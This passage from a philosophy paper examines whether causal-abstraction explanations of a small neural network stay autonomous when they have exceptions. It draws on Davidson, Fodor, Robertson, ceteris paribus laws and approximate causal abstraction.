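Davidson wanted to reconcile three claims that seem to conflict. The first is that mental events cause physical events, as when someone's decisions lead to the sinking of a battleship. The second is that where one event causes another, a strict law covers them. The third is that there are no strict laws for predicting and explaining mental events. He proposed that a mental event with physical causes or effects is a physical event, and that the strict law applies to it only under its physical description.

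This leaves room for rough generalizations about the mind. Davidson distinguishes two kinds of rough generalization. People could improve a *homonomic* generalization by adding conditions in the same general vocabulary. A *heteronomic* generalization gives them reason to believe that a precise law is at work, but they can state it only in a different vocabulary. Davidson finds homonomic generalizations in physics, but he thinks that generalizations linking the mental and the physical are heteronomic.

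In these terms, step 3 is the claim that "if both pairs mismatch, the network answers 'same'" is heteronomic. The generalization is nearly always right on ordinary inputs, but the precise condition behind it concerns the sizes of the gaps.

Davidson's reason for calling psychological generalizations heteronomic doesn't apply to the circuit. He argues that we can attribute a belief to a person only by fitting it into a pattern of other beliefs, desires and intentions that makes the person largely consistent and rational. Physical descriptions don't have to meet this standard, so he expects no strict laws connecting the two. Describing a pair of numbers as "same" or "different" doesn't depend on such a standard either. The critic can still use Davidson's distinction, but has to show separately that generalizations about the circuit are heteronomic.

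Davidson also draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He supposes that most practical knowledge and most science are heteronomic, and he doesn't treat that as a defect. He even holds that we can view human action as autonomous only because no strict laws govern the mental. By "autonomy" he means freedom or self-rule rather than conditional irrelevance, so this doesn't refute step 5. But the critic can't cite him for support on the value of heteronomic generalizations.

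### Smolensky on approximate descriptions

In the 1980s, the traditional models of thinking were programs that manipulated symbols standing for familiar concepts. Smolensky defended "connectionist" models, which are neural networks made of many simple units. In these models, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. He proposed that complete, formal and precise descriptions of intuitive thinking are generally tractable only at the level of the units, and that descriptions in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. He compared the conceptual descriptions to classical mechanics, which approximates quantum mechanics well under the right conditions.

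One of his examples is a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. Its knowledge of Ohm's law is spread over many units rather than stored as a rule, and each unit encodes a permitted combination of changes in current, voltage and resistance. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always gives the answer the law requires. But because it works by satisfying as many small constraints as possible, it can violate the law when the information is inconsistent or time is short.

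Smolensky also offers a reason to accept something like step 1. He writes that if a level can be described exactly, one can ignore every level below it when predicting high-level behaviour. The description in terms of concepts isn't exact, so anyone who wants exact predictions has to look at the units.

He does not reject higher-level theories. He thinks successful lower-level theories generally enrich higher-level ones, explain where those succeed and fail, and fill in where they are inadequate. This fits with step 4, but it does not imply that the higher-level theories have lost their standing.

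The philosopher Robert Van Gulick argued in a commentary printed with the article that Smolensky finds a conflict between the two kinds of model only because he demands an exact, complete and precise description. Van Gulick wrote that it isn't clear what that demand means, and he doubted that any level of description would meet it, since brains probably fit even the connectionist models only approximately. He thought it more important to ask which level has the powerful generalizations that help us understand how thinking works.

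Van Gulick's doubt about exactness is reasonable for brains but weaker for artificial networks, because the equations for the units define the system. His point about generalizations still holds. He follows Hilary Putnam in expecting high-level regularities to matter most when they stay the same across large variations in the underlying structure. Low-level structure matters most when variations in it strongly affect the high-level result. The pair-comparing network has regions where each condition holds.

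### Four ways to correct the circuit

Whether the exceptions really force anyone to cite low-level detail depends on how researchers correct for them. They have at least four options.

A researcher can narrow the domain by claiming only that the circuit describes the network on whole numbers from 0 to 199. That domain contains no exceptions, so step 2 is false of it, and the restriction doesn't mention units or weights. But it excludes many inputs on which the circuit would have been right, such as (0, 300, 0, 300). To exclude only the exceptions, the researcher would have to say that neither gap may be more than 199 times the other unless one of them is 0. So narrowing the domain supports step 3 only if the boundary has to be exact.

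An explanation restricted to a hand-picked domain is little help in predicting what happens outside it. Geiger and colleagues point out that people almost never want to understand just one precisely defined behaviour. If we explain a child's ability to compare pairs of shapes and faces by the circuit, we expect the child to be able to compare pairs of arrows too.

Some of the exceptions may be mere performance errors. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition treat many of a speaker's mistakes this way, as effects of limited memory or attention that reveal little about the speaker's underlying competence. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, allow that a language model's errors may likewise not always show a lack of competence. But they note that claims about performance limits need independent support, because otherwise people can invoke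 them just to protect a theory. Smolensky's electrical example has some such support, since giving the network more time makes the right answer more likely. The pair-comparing network has no time limit or noise that could explain its errors, and the same weights produce both its right and its wrong answers.

A researcher can keep B1 and B2 and change the rule the circuit applies to them. This works when the circuit's rule is simply wrong. The correction needs no new vocabulary, so it counts against step 3, and the original generalization was what Davidson calls homonomic.

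It doesn't work for the split, because changing the output for two mismatched pairs from "same" to "different" would fix all the exceptions but break all the ordinary cases with two mismatches. In the earlier example with random gaps between 0 and 1, the share of inputs that the circuit gets wrong would rise from about 0.13% to almost 25%.

Changing how B1 and B2 are computed doesn't help either, as long as each depends only on its own pair and the circuit outputs "same" when the two variables are equal. The network treats gaps of 1 and 100 as the same relation, and likewise 100 and 200, but not 1 and 200. An equality test can't reproduce that pattern, because if 1 and 100 get the same value, and 100 and 200 do too, then so do 1 and 200. This is good evidence for step 3, understood as a claim about this circuit's vocabulary.

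The obvious remedy is to let the model record gap sizes. The first two hidden units already belong to B1, and an alignment doesn't allow two variables to share units, so the simplest version replaces B1 and B2 with the gaps S1 and S2. A gap of 0 means the pair matches. The model now outputs "same" if both gaps are 0, or if both are above 0 and neither is more than 199 times the other. It fits the network exactly on all real inputs and still leaves out the second hidden layer.

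Researchers do have to go beyond "same" and "different", as step 3 implies, but it is much less clear that they have to cite low-level detail, as step 4 requires. A gap is the distance between two numbers, and a researcher could discover the threshold of 199 by trying different inputs, without seeing the weight 0.99. Someone who counts ordinary talk about numbers as part of the high-level vocabulary could say that the generalization was homonomic all along.

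There are also intermediate cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* criticizes Davidson for treating his distinction as exhaustive, since he hasn't ruled out strict laws that mix two vocabularies. For the network, a mixed rule might keep "both pairs mismatch" and add a condition on the numbers in the hidden units. Such a rule cites low-level detail but still needs the high-level term.

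Finally, a researcher can use the circuit for ordinary inputs and run the network itself on the exceptions. This is the clearest case of a low-level correction and the best fit for steps 3 and 4. The researcher needs a way to recognize exceptions beforehand. If the test uses gap sizes, the researcher already has the variables for a better high-level model. If the only test is to run the network every time and check whether its output differs from the circuit's, the circuit contributes nothing to the predictions.

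But researchers don't necessarily have to use the network's low-level details to handle a case just because they can. For a large trained network, those details may provide the only correction available, because nobody knows what the exceptions have in common. There may be no high-level description that covers the exceptions, or there may be one that nobody has found yet.

### From the exceptions to the other cases

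If the critic is right that the exceptions need low-level detail, and step 1 is also right, then the circuit is not autonomous for the whole domain. But it doesn't follow that gap sizes belong in the explanation of every outcome, because outcomes that aren't exceptions may still have explanations free of low-level detail.

Whether the exceptions undermine the high-level explanation of a run depends on which of the four combinations of B1 and B2 the run falls under. If at least one pair matches, the circuit is always right, and the gap size makes no difference once B1 and B2 are fixed. For example, "one pair matches and the other doesn't" fully explains the answer "different", even though there are exceptions when neither pair matches.

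The critic has a better case when both pairs mismatch, even about inputs that the circuit gets right. The network answers "same" to (0, 1, 0, 1), but the fact that both pairs mismatch can't be the whole reason, because both pairs also mismatch in (0, 200, 0, 1), and there the network doesn't answer "same". The answer also depends on neither gap being more than 199 times the other. An exception therefore casts doubt on the explanation of every case that shares its high-level description.

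With the earlier random gaps, only about one input in 796 is an exception, but both pairs mismatch in one input out of four. So the explanation is incomplete for a quarter of the inputs, a much larger share than the error rate, and unaffected for the rest.

Davidson would probably object to the critic's conclusion even for that quarter. He thinks a rough generalization can support the explanation of a particular event by giving us reason to believe that some precise regularity underlies the case, even if we can't state it. On that view, a researcher can explain the answer to (0, 1, 0, 1) by citing the two mismatches, without mentioning the threshold. This explanation is less complete than one that includes the threshold, and whether it is good enough depends on how much step 1 requires.

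### The redundancy version

A critic can also argue more directly that the high-level explanation is redundant, even on the inputs where the circuit is right. The formula for y gives the network's answer on every input, including these. The critic may say that researchers need the formula for the exceptions anyway, and that once they have it, they gain nothing by keeping the circuit.

But the formula also covers every case when the algorithm fits exactly. The weights determine all the answers on binary inputs, just as they do on real-valued ones. If complete low-level coverage made a high-level explanation redundant, every algorithm for every network would be redundant however well it fit, so the exceptions would make no difference.

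The exceptions do affect which account a researcher needs. The circuit is enough to predict the network's answers on binary inputs, but on real inputs the researcher would need the weights or something equivalent. This is Smolensky's principle about ignoring lower levels, and it gives the redundancy version of the argument some support, but only as a claim about what exact prediction requires.

A complete low-level description of a network may not explain its behavior. Millière and Buckner note that someone could in principle write out a large language model as one enormous mathematical function. They argue that this description alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context, because it wouldn't reveal which causal mechanisms lead from input to output. Their argument is weaker for the pair-comparing network, whose one-line formula makes it easy to see why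 the exceptions occur. The case that a network's weights alone explain what it does gets weaker as the network gets larger.

Stich went further in *From connectionism to eliminativism* (1988), another commentary on Smolensky's article. He argued that if only the low-level laws are exact, then theories that explain thinking by symbols are false and, where the connectionist models prove better, the symbols don't exist. He compared the symbols to caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought carried heat. The theory of caloric produced explanations and increasingly accurate predictions for many years, but the kinetic theory did better, and scientists concluded that caloric didn't exist.

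Stich admits that showing a theory to be false doesn't always show that its objects don't exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about how the planets move, but Copernicus and Galileo didn't show that there were no planets. Stich suggests that whether we keep the old theory's objects depends on whether the new theory contains anything we could identify with them. He thought connectionist networks had nothing that could serve as symbols, since they spread each piece of information over many units and retraining shifts weights throughout the network.

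By Stich's own test, B1 is more like a planet than like caloric, because it corresponds to two particular hidden units and has the right value even in the exceptional cases. The circuit is wrong about how B1 and B2 affect the answer, but that is no reason to deny that the network has states corresponding to them.

### Which steps the replies deny

If step 1 is true, step 5 follows from step 4. Someone who accepts that a full account of the domain must cite low-level detail can still call the circuit autonomous only by rejecting or weakening step 1.

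One reply is that this argument fails because the special sciences have exceptions too. Biologists and economists rely on generalizations that sometimes fail, and they often turn to another science to explain the failures. If biology and economics are still autonomous, an explanation can be autonomous without getting every outcome in its domain right.

If autonomy comes in degrees, step 1 is wrong to treat it as all or nothing, and its "only if" should be "to the extent that". The remaining steps would then show only that the circuit is less autonomous on real inputs than on binary ones.

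Those who reply that a poor fit counts against only one abstraction need not dispute step 1. They deny step 3 if "the high-level vocabulary" means every vocabulary above the level of units and weights. If it means only the terms of this circuit, they can accept step 3 and deny that step 4 follows, because another high-level model may have the missing terms, as the model with gap sizes does. William Bechtel, also replying to Smolensky in 1988, made a similar suggestion about theories of thinking. He proposed applying Smolensky's thesis only to the symbolic accounts that existed at the time, not to those that researchers might develop after learning from the lower level.

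## Reply: the laws of the special sciences have exceptions too

Biologists, psychologists and economists rely on generalizations that sometimes fail. People who want something usually take steps to get it, for example, but a stroke can leave someone unable to move. Psychologists can't explain that failure in terms of beliefs and desires, so they turn to neurology. Few people conclude from such exceptions that psychology has no autonomy.

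The parity argument is that algorithms describing neural networks deserve the same treatment as the special sciences. According to step 1 of the critic's argument, an autonomous explanation must account for every outcome in its domain without citing low-level detail. If that were right, psychology, biology and even thermodynamics would not be autonomous. But they are, so step 1 must be false.

One good example is enough to refute step 1, because that step covers all high-level explanations. Showing that a particular algorithm is autonomous takes more, since its exceptions might be worse than those of thermodynamics, or of a different kind.

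### Why Fodor expects exceptions

Fodor explained in 1974 how the special sciences could have exceptions even if physics has none. Under the strict kind of reduction he rejects, such exceptions would be impossible. Suppose a special science has a law that S1 events lead to S2 events, and P1 and P2 are the matching physical kinds. If every S1 event were a P1 event, every P1 event led to a P2 event, and every P2 event were an S2 event, then every S1 event would lead to an S2 event. A reductionist could let the bridge laws have exceptions, but would then have to give up the claim that every S1 event is a P1 event.

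Fodor replaces the single physical kind P1 with a list of physical forms that an S1 event can take. Physical laws lead from most of these forms to some form of S2. But an S1 event may take a form from which no physical law leads to S2. The special-science law then fails, even though the event is physical and no physical law has failed.

The pair-comparing network with real-valued inputs fits this description well. S1 events are runs in which both pairs mismatch, and S2 events are answers of "same". The low-level forms are the possible sizes of the two gaps. Gaps of 1 and 1 or of 100 and 1 lead to "same", but gaps of 200 and 1 lead to "different". This last case is an exception to the circuit's rule, even though the formula for the output y has no exceptions.

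Fodor also explains why scientists shouldn't try to remove every exception. Economists could define a separate kind of money for each of its physical forms. Their laws would then have no exceptions, but they could no longer state any law about money in general. So they keep the broad kind, accept some exceptions, and expect a lower-level science to explain them. Only physicists can't do this, because there is no science at a lower level than physics.

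Fodor therefore sees the need for low-level corrections as a normal division of labour, while the critic sees it as a defect. But this doesn't yet refute step 1, because Fodor uses "autonomy" to mean irreducibility, whereas step 1 is about whether low-level detail becomes irrelevant once the high-level facts are fixed. Fodor's exceptions are splits, in which low-level detail still matters. The parity argument needs an account of autonomy in step 1's sense that allows for some splits.

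The reply also needs to compare exceptions of the same kind. *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts 1999) discusses the law that a metal bar expands in proportion to the change in its temperature. A heated bar may fail to expand because someone is hammering on its ends, but the hammering is outside interference, not one of the physical forms that heat can take. Nothing interferes with the pair-comparing network when it answers "different" to gaps of 200 and 1. The network's exceptions resemble the ones that Fodor describes, so cases like the hammered bar give the reply little support.

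### Deviant microstates and background conditions

Robertson provides the missing account. The same high-level fact, such as a system's temperature, can hold in many low-level states, or microstates. Most of them lead to the usual result. Robertson calls the rest "deviant", a term she takes from statistical mechanics.

One of her examples comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Some patterns of cells, called gliders, travel diagonally at a quarter of the maximum speed. Anyone who knows where a glider is can predict its later position without checking the rest of the grid, except in the deviant microstates, where debris gets in the glider's way and destroys it.

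If there are deviant microstates, the high-level fact can't exactly screen off the low-level detail. Robertson therefore requires only that adding the low-level detail leave the outcome's probability approximately the same, which she takes to mean that most of the time the detail doesn't matter.

The network shows why the words "most of the time" matter. With random gaps between 0 and 1, the probability of "same" given two mismatches is 198/199, or about 0.995. Given the exact gaps, it is 1 in an ordinary case and 0 in an exception. The two probabilities are nearly equal for almost every pair of gaps, but they differ by about 0.995 in the exceptions. So approximate screening off, in this sense, is a claim about how common the deviant states are.

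Robertson argues that we can often recover exactness by adding background conditions that rule out the deviant states. For example, Snell's law, which describes how light bends as it passes from one material to another, holds only for materials that have the same optical properties in every direction. She also imagines a gene that protects smokers from the cancers that smoking causes. The microstates of smokers with this gene are deviant, but the exceptions disappear if we add the condition that the smoker doesn't have the gene.

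The precision people need depends on their purpose. "Smoking causes cancer" is good enough for health policy, but a doctor treating one patient may want to know about the patient's genes. Even the most detailed conditions might not predict who gets cancer, because some mutations may be truly random. Those conditions can still screen off exactly, even though they give cancer a probability below 1, because there is no further detail to cite. A network with fixed weights has no such randomness, so exceptions to its high-level explanations always have a low-level explanation.

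For the pair-comparing network, the background condition is the limit on the ratio of the gaps, and someone may have to study the weights to discover it. Robertson doesn't think this threatens autonomy, because she thinks autonomy is compatible with reduction and that a reduction can help scientists find the right conditions. On her view, even if the critic is right that a full account needs low-level detail, it doesn't follow that the high-level explanation isn't autonomous.

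Robertson also attributes autonomy to individual facts rather than whole theories, so one theory can cover both facts that are autonomous and facts that aren't. Evolutionary biologists can explain why European robins migrate without mentioning quantum mechanics, but an explanation of how a robin navigates requires it. Step 1, by contrast, makes the explanation of every outcome in a domain depend on the hardest cases. When at least one pair matches, B1 and B2 screen off the sizes of the gaps exactly, so on her view the exceptions elsewhere don't take away the autonomy of those answers.

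But adding background conditions can make bad rules exact as well as good ones. For example, the rule that the network answers "different" whenever both pairs mismatch is nearly always wrong, but it becomes exact if we add the condition that one gap is more than 199 times the other. If any condition is allowed, every rule that is ever right can be made exact, so exactness no longer distinguishes good rules from bad ones.

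### The dispute over "other things being equal"

Philosophers have long argued about this problem for ceteris paribus laws, which hold only "other things being equal". Earman and Roberts give the example that prices rise when demand rises and supply stays constant. This isn't strictly true, because a natural disaster or an outbreak of mass irrationality could prevent it. Nobody can list everything that might interfere, and if economists just add "unless something interferes", they seem to be claiming only that prices will rise unless they don't. Lange posed the problem as a dilemma, with such a law being either false or empty.

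Stephen Schiffer made a version of this objection to psychology. Many microphysical conditions that match no state a psychologist would recognize could stop people from pursuing what they want. If psychologists can't say in their own terms which conditions have to hold, it is unclear what definite claim they are making.

Fodor replied in 1991 with what he called completers. Suppose the law is that thirsty people drink. Thirst can take many physical forms, and none of them guarantees drinking. A completer is a further condition, such as water within reach and working muscles, that guarantees drinking when combined with a particular form of thirst but not on its own. Fodor considered the idea that a ceteris paribus law is true if every physical form of its first state, here thirst, has a completer.

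He gave this up because Schiffer had argued that some forms probably have no completer. His revised proposal allows a form to lack a completer for one law, as long as it has completers for enough other laws about the same state. Earman and Roberts report Mott's objection that this would make it a law that thirsty people eat salt, other things being equal. Hardly any form of thirst has a completer for that supposed law, but all of them have completers for the many genuine laws about thirst. Silverberg suggested also requiring that enough forms have a completer for the law itself. This blocks the salt example, but "enough" is about as vague as "other things being equal".

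The pair-comparing network does worse on Fodor's revised test than psychology does. If the rest of the network runs normally, nothing added to gaps of 200 and 1 can produce the answer "same", so that form of "both pairs mismatch" has no completer. Thirst could make up for such a failure because it figures in many other laws, but the circuit has only one rule about two mismatches. Fodor left open whether a law must pass his test, so this doesn't settle the matter, but it does show that a psychological state has a kind of support that a variable in a very small algorithm lacks.

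Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey accept that scientists can't list all the exceptions to a law in advance, but require every exception to have an independent explanation. Whatever explains the failure must also explain something else, which neither follows logically from the failure nor depends on it causally. This requirement is meant to stop people from inventing an excuse each time a law fails.

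Earman and Roberts's counterexample to the test is the supposed law that all spheres conduct electricity, other things being equal. If a sphere doesn't conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and also explains some of its thermal properties. The supposed law therefore passes the test, although being a sphere has nothing to do with conducting electricity. They conclude that the test must also require the first property in a law to be relevant to the second, and they doubt that anyone can explain this relevance without already relying on the idea of a law.

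### The independence test applied to the network

The network's exceptions pass Pietroski and Rey's test. With gaps of 200 and 1, the answer is "different" because the first gap is more than 199 times the second. The ratio of the gaps also helps to explain the size of y, which the answer "different" alone doesn't determine. With the second gap at 1, y is 0.01 when the first gap is 200, 1.01 when it is 300, and 3.01 when it is 500.

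The gaps explain the numbers in the second hidden layer as well as y. With gaps of 200 and 1, the first unit in that layer holds 199. The network computes these numbers before the answer, so they don't depend causally on it. The exception therefore has an independent explanation even if one objects that y = 0.01 is just a more precise description of the answer, and so doesn't count as something else the gaps explain.

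Nearly any exception in a neural network would pass this test, because an internal state that explains a wrong answer will usually also explain the values of some other units. Someone could propose, for example, that the network answers "same" whenever the room is warm. The gaps explain every failure of this rule and other things too, so the rule would pass, even though it is no better than the rule about spheres.

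Researchers have an advantage over Earman and Roberts here because they can use Woodward's definition of relevance, which refers to interventions rather than laws. Changing B1 often changes the answer, but changing the room's temperature doesn't, so this definition allows the circuit's rule and excludes the rule about warm rooms.

Some bad rules satisfy both relevance and independence. One is that the network answers "same" whenever x1 is above 0. Changing x1 can change the answer, and every failure has an independent explanation, but the rule may be wrong half the time. To prefer the circuit's rule for two mismatches, we also have to consider how often each rule is right.

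### How often the exceptions occur

Thermodynamics is the parity argument's best example because its exceptions are so rare. According to its second law, the entropy of a closed system never decreases. Statistical mechanics allows molecular motions that would violate this law permanently, but physicists think these motions have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of possible states. Temporary violations also occur, and some are visible through a low-power microscope in Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles. A violation large enough to notice without a microscope is extremely unlikely.

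Earman and Roberts use this example to work out what a respectable law with exceptions would look like. They suggest three conditions:

1. Scientists in the field can't systematically produce violations that they can describe in its terms and bring about with its techniques.
2. There are conditions under which the law is true or approximately true.
3. Those conditions hold in most of the law's intended applications.

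Thermodynamics meets all three conditions, and Earman and Roberts call such generalizations "near-laws". Inventors have long tried to build machines that exploit the temporary violations, and have always failed. The reduction to statistical mechanics also gives "most" a definite meaning, because physicists can measure what share of the possible states is deviant. Earman and Roberts doubt that "most" has such a meaning in psychology and economics. They regard ceteris paribus laws there as work in progress toward more definite claims.

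The pair-comparing network has a precise low-level theory too, but "most" is definite only once someone chooses the inputs. The circuit's rule for two mismatches is right 198 times out of 199 with random gaps between 0 and 1, but always wrong on the earlier inputs that gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 0%. Earman and Roberts ask about intended applications, so a researcher who proposes an algorithm should say which inputs it is meant for.

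The first condition is harder to meet. Nobody can build a machine that violates the laws of thermodynamics, but anyone can break the network's high-level rule by entering (0, 200, 0, 1). If the high-level vocabulary includes numbers, the researcher can describe such violations and produce them at will, so the rule fails the condition. If the vocabulary contains only "same" and "different", the rule meets the condition, but only because the researcher has no terms to describe the violations. The critic's step 3 depends on this narrow vocabulary, so a critic who relies on step 3 can't also object that the rule fails the first condition.

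Some laws in the comparison are less reliable than the second law of thermodynamics. Lipton (1999), in *All Else Being Equal*, points out that many ceteris paribus laws seem to have no exact instances. Planets move in ellipses, other things being equal, but no planet's path is exactly an ellipse, because the other planets pull on it. An explanation can therefore be useful even if it is never exactly right. But the planets stay close to their ellipses, while an exception in the pair-comparing network reverses the answer, so any measure of autonomy by degrees would have to depend on the size of errors as well as their number.

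The second law of thermodynamics is enough to refute step 1, but it does little to support an algorithm that is wrong in one case out of five. Defenders of such an algorithm would need to find a precedent with exceptions about as common and as serious, and show that the precedent is autonomous in the relevant sense.

### A low-level theory that anyone can run

Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate what it will do, so network researchers have a low-level alternative to high-level explanations. Economists don't, because nobody can calculate stock prices from particle physics. This difference might seem to undermine the comparison between neural networks and the special sciences.

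How much this matters depends partly on Woodward's distinction between an explanation that exists in principle and one that somebody has displayed. Even if the behaviour of the stock market follows from fundamental physics, pointing this out doesn't tell anyone what stock prices depend on. To display an explanation, a researcher has to give information that shows others how the outcome would change if the cited factors were different. In physics this usually means writing down equations and solving them. Woodward compares the distinction to the difference between claiming that a theorem has a proof and producing the proof. He thinks the distinction is objective, even though human abilities influence which explanations people manage to produce.

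Economists can therefore defend their explanations by pointing out that physicists have offered no rival. But the pair-comparing network has a rival explanation, the formula for y, which shows how the answer depends on the gaps in every case, including the exceptions. Defenders of the circuit explanation have to appeal to other grounds, such as simplicity.

Large trained networks are harder to classify. Woodward allows a displayed derivation to be one that no human can follow, but he also wants people to be able to read off a pattern of dependence. A complete record of a network's calculations on one input doesn't show such a pattern, because it gives only one output. A researcher could run the network on thousands of other inputs, but someone would still have to find the pattern in the results. For a large network, having the weights is therefore closer to having an explanation in principle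 than to having one on display. Researchers with the weights are still much closer to a displayed explanation than economists are with particle physics.

Whether this difference matters also depends on why the special sciences are autonomous. Geiger and colleagues imagine scientists who can record and manipulate brain activity without limit. They note that many authors have expected such scientists to remain far from understanding thought, and that researchers who study artificial networks are already in nearly this position. Fodor considered a similar case, in which brains were on the outside and people could look at them. He thought we might still need psychology, because neurology might not contain the categories that psychologists use to state their generalizations.

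If Fodor is right, easy access to the low level doesn't weaken a high-level explanation. The same is true on Robertson's account, since whether one fact screens off another doesn't depend on what anyone can calculate. The comparison fails only for people who think the special sciences are autonomous because physics is too hard to apply. They have no similar reason to call the circuit autonomous.

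### One network or many

Gresham's law applies to wampum, dollar bills and cheques, but an algorithm may describe only one network. This weakens Fodor's reason for tolerating exceptions, which was that scientists would lose their general laws if they removed them. A researcher who cares about only one pair-comparing network can remove every exception by replacing B1 and B2 with the sizes of the gaps, and would lose very little.

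An explanation can be good without being general, however. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, argues that the generalizations it uses need to be invariant, meaning that they would continue to hold under some range of interventions on their variables. A generalization can be invariant even if it has exceptions and refers to particular objects. Woodward's main example is Mendel's law of segregation, according to which half of an organism's sex cells carry one member of each pair of genes and half carry the other. Biologists use it to explain how common different genes become. They can also work out that in a population that didn't follow the law, one form of a gene would completely replace the other.

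The circuit has this kind of invariance. If both pairs mismatch and the answer is "same", making the first pair match changes the answer to "different", as the circuit predicts. So the circuit can help explain the network's answers even if only one such network exists. Invariance alone doesn't make the circuit autonomous, since the sizes of the gaps may still matter.

Fodor's reason for accepting exceptions applies again when there are several networks. Suppose one uses 0.99 in its output formula and another uses 0.999, so that their thresholds are 199 and 1,999. An exact model of each network must include that network's threshold. The circuit leaves out the thresholds and describes what the networks have in common, much as Gresham's law leaves out the physical form of money. The circuit may apply even more widely, because Geiger and colleagues report that it also describes a network that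 learned the task through training, though under a less direct alignment.

Lange (2002) suggests that an inexact law can also have some independence because it may remain reliable even under suppositions that violate the fundamental laws of physics. It would then have a kind of necessity that those laws lack, and no explanation at the level of physics could replace the one it provides. His example is island biogeography, the study of species that live on islands. Changing 0.99 to 0.999 makes the old formula for y false of the network, but the circuit is still right about nearly all inputs with random gaps. This resembles Lange's case only partly, because changing a weight doesn't violate any law of physics.

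### Denying autonomy to both

A critic can accept that algorithms and the special sciences are alike and conclude that neither is autonomous. This reverses the parity argument, which relies on the assumption that the special sciences are autonomous.

Robertson defends a weaker form of autonomy than Fodor does, and two objections to his view of the special sciences don't apply to hers. Todorović and Bregant (2025) argue in *Sacrificing Natural Kinds* that Fodor's view conflicts with the success of cognitive science, which combines methods and explanations from disciplines at different levels. Loewer objects to the idea that special-science laws are independent of physical facts. Robertson accepts that physical facts determine high-level ones and that biologists and doctors make good use of physics, as with MRI scans. She claims only that much of the low-level detail stops mattering once the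 high-level facts are given.

Earman and Roberts offer the critic a better model. They think that the special sciences have no strict laws and that ceteris paribus laws can't serve as real laws. But they also think these sciences can be perfectly good science, because a science doesn't have to resemble fundamental physics. Social scientists can establish, for example, that two variables are correlated in a certain population when certain other factors are held constant. Such a claim is definite and testable, needs no ceteris paribus clause, and may help to explain particular events. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) suggest that when scientists write "ceteris paribus", they are pointing to more respectable claims of this sort.

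Researchers can make the same kind of claim about a neural network. For example, with random gaps, the circuit and the pair-comparing network agree in about 795 of 796 interchange interventions. This claim is definite, applies to a specified set of inputs, and is true whether or not the circuit counts as autonomous.

A critic who takes this position can keep step 1, but the conclusion becomes much less damaging, because "not autonomous" also describes the second law of thermodynamics and Mendel's law, which scientists still accept. To show that algorithmic explanations in particular are flawed, the critic would have to argue from a difference between the cases, such as exceptions that are too common or a low-level explanation that is easy to display.

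The parity argument therefore shows that if thermodynamics is autonomous, in the sense that molecular detail is almost always irrelevant given the large-scale facts, then step 1 is false, and needing a low-level explanation for some exceptions doesn't by itself destroy autonomy. Any test that replaces step 1 has to allow some exceptions, but the argument doesn't determine how many. The circuit might pass such a test on random gaps, where its least reliable rule holds 198 times out of 199, but it would fail on inputs where that rule never holds.

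## Reply: autonomy comes in degrees

If an autonomous explanation can have some exceptions, we have to ask how many. One answer is that there is no threshold, because a high-level explanation is autonomous to the extent that low-level detail stops mattering given the high-level facts. On this view, Step 1 of the critic's argument is too strict, since it treats an explanation that fails once in a million cases just like one that always fails. If we weaken Step 1 to allow for degrees, the critic can conclude only that some explanations are less autonomous than others.

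Anyone who gives this reply has to say how to measure autonomy. Interchange intervention accuracy, which researchers already report, is a poor measure of it because it measures how well an algorithm fits the network, and fit can get worse while autonomy increases.

### Partial autonomy

Robertson compares a special science to an autonomous region, which governs itself in some ways but may depend on the state for money or trade agreements. She thinks philosophers have wrongly assumed that autonomy must be either full, so that physics doesn't matter at all, or merely apparent. On her account, it is partial in three respects:

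1. Low-level facts always matter in one way, because they determine which high-level facts hold. Water can't be at 100°C regardless of what its molecules are doing.
2. Deviant microstates can make screening off approximate, or limit it to certain timescales.
3. Autonomy belongs to particular facts, so a theory can contain some facts that are autonomous and some that aren't.

High-level facts depend on low-level ones however good the fit is. On binary inputs the circuit fits exactly, and the hidden units still determine B1 and B2. But exceptions and coverage vary with the fit, and they can vary separately. When at least one pair matches, B1 and B2 screen off the gaps completely, no matter how often they fail to when both pairs mismatch.

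Robertson also says that a fact is more autonomous the more other facts it is autonomous from. This helps even in the troublesome case of two mismatches. The network's answer then depends on the ratio of the gaps, but not on which number in a pair is larger. The answer also stays the same if we add 1,000 to both numbers in a pair or double all four inputs. So the split makes one low-level quantity relevant and leaves a lot of other detail irrelevant. An error rate counts the failures but doesn't measure how much detail one would need to predict them.

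### Woodward's weaker condition

Woodward presents strict conditional irrelevance as a limiting case and admits that it may not be common. He suggests relaxing it so that low-level detail need only be irrelevant for most or almost all low-level values, with rare exceptions, or for all values within some large interval that includes the most likely ones.

The pair-comparing network can illustrate both. If its inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 199, there are no exceptions. If the gaps are random numbers between 0 and 1, one in 199 cases with two mismatches is an exception. These exceptions are rare, but not as rare as those in Woodward's gas example, which have measure zero. A researcher who tried a few thousand random inputs would probably find some.

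He accepts that many high-level explanations are therefore not fully autonomous, but doesn't find this disappointing. Neurobiological variables probably affect many psychological phenomena even when the psychological variables are held constant. If so, an explanation that includes both kinds of variable is better than a purely psychological one. It doesn't follow that adding fundamental physics would improve it further. On this view, discovering that the gaps matter is a reason to include them in the explanation, but not to cite every weight.

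Woodward also answers the suspicion that "almost irrelevant" just means "not worth the trouble". A factor's rarity is a fact about the world and doesn't depend on how much effort it would take to include the factor in a model, although researchers do weigh that effort when they decide whether to include it.

### How to measure an approximate abstraction

Exact abstraction requires that running the network under an intervention and then translating the result gives the same high-level state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, relax this requirement by measuring the distance between the two states. The high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction if this distance is at most α for every permitted intervention in every context, where a context is a setting of the factors outside the model,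 such as a network's input. Exact abstraction is the case where α is 0.

Beckers and colleagues use a climate model of El Niño as their running example. The low-level model has variables for wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points across the Pacific, while the high-level model has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern. The high-level model predicts the effects of the wind only approximately, and they think this is generally true of high-level models in science.

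They leave the choice of distance to the researcher, because people care about different things. Someone who doesn't care about a variable can give it zero weight. Interchange intervention accuracy gives zero weight to every variable except the output.

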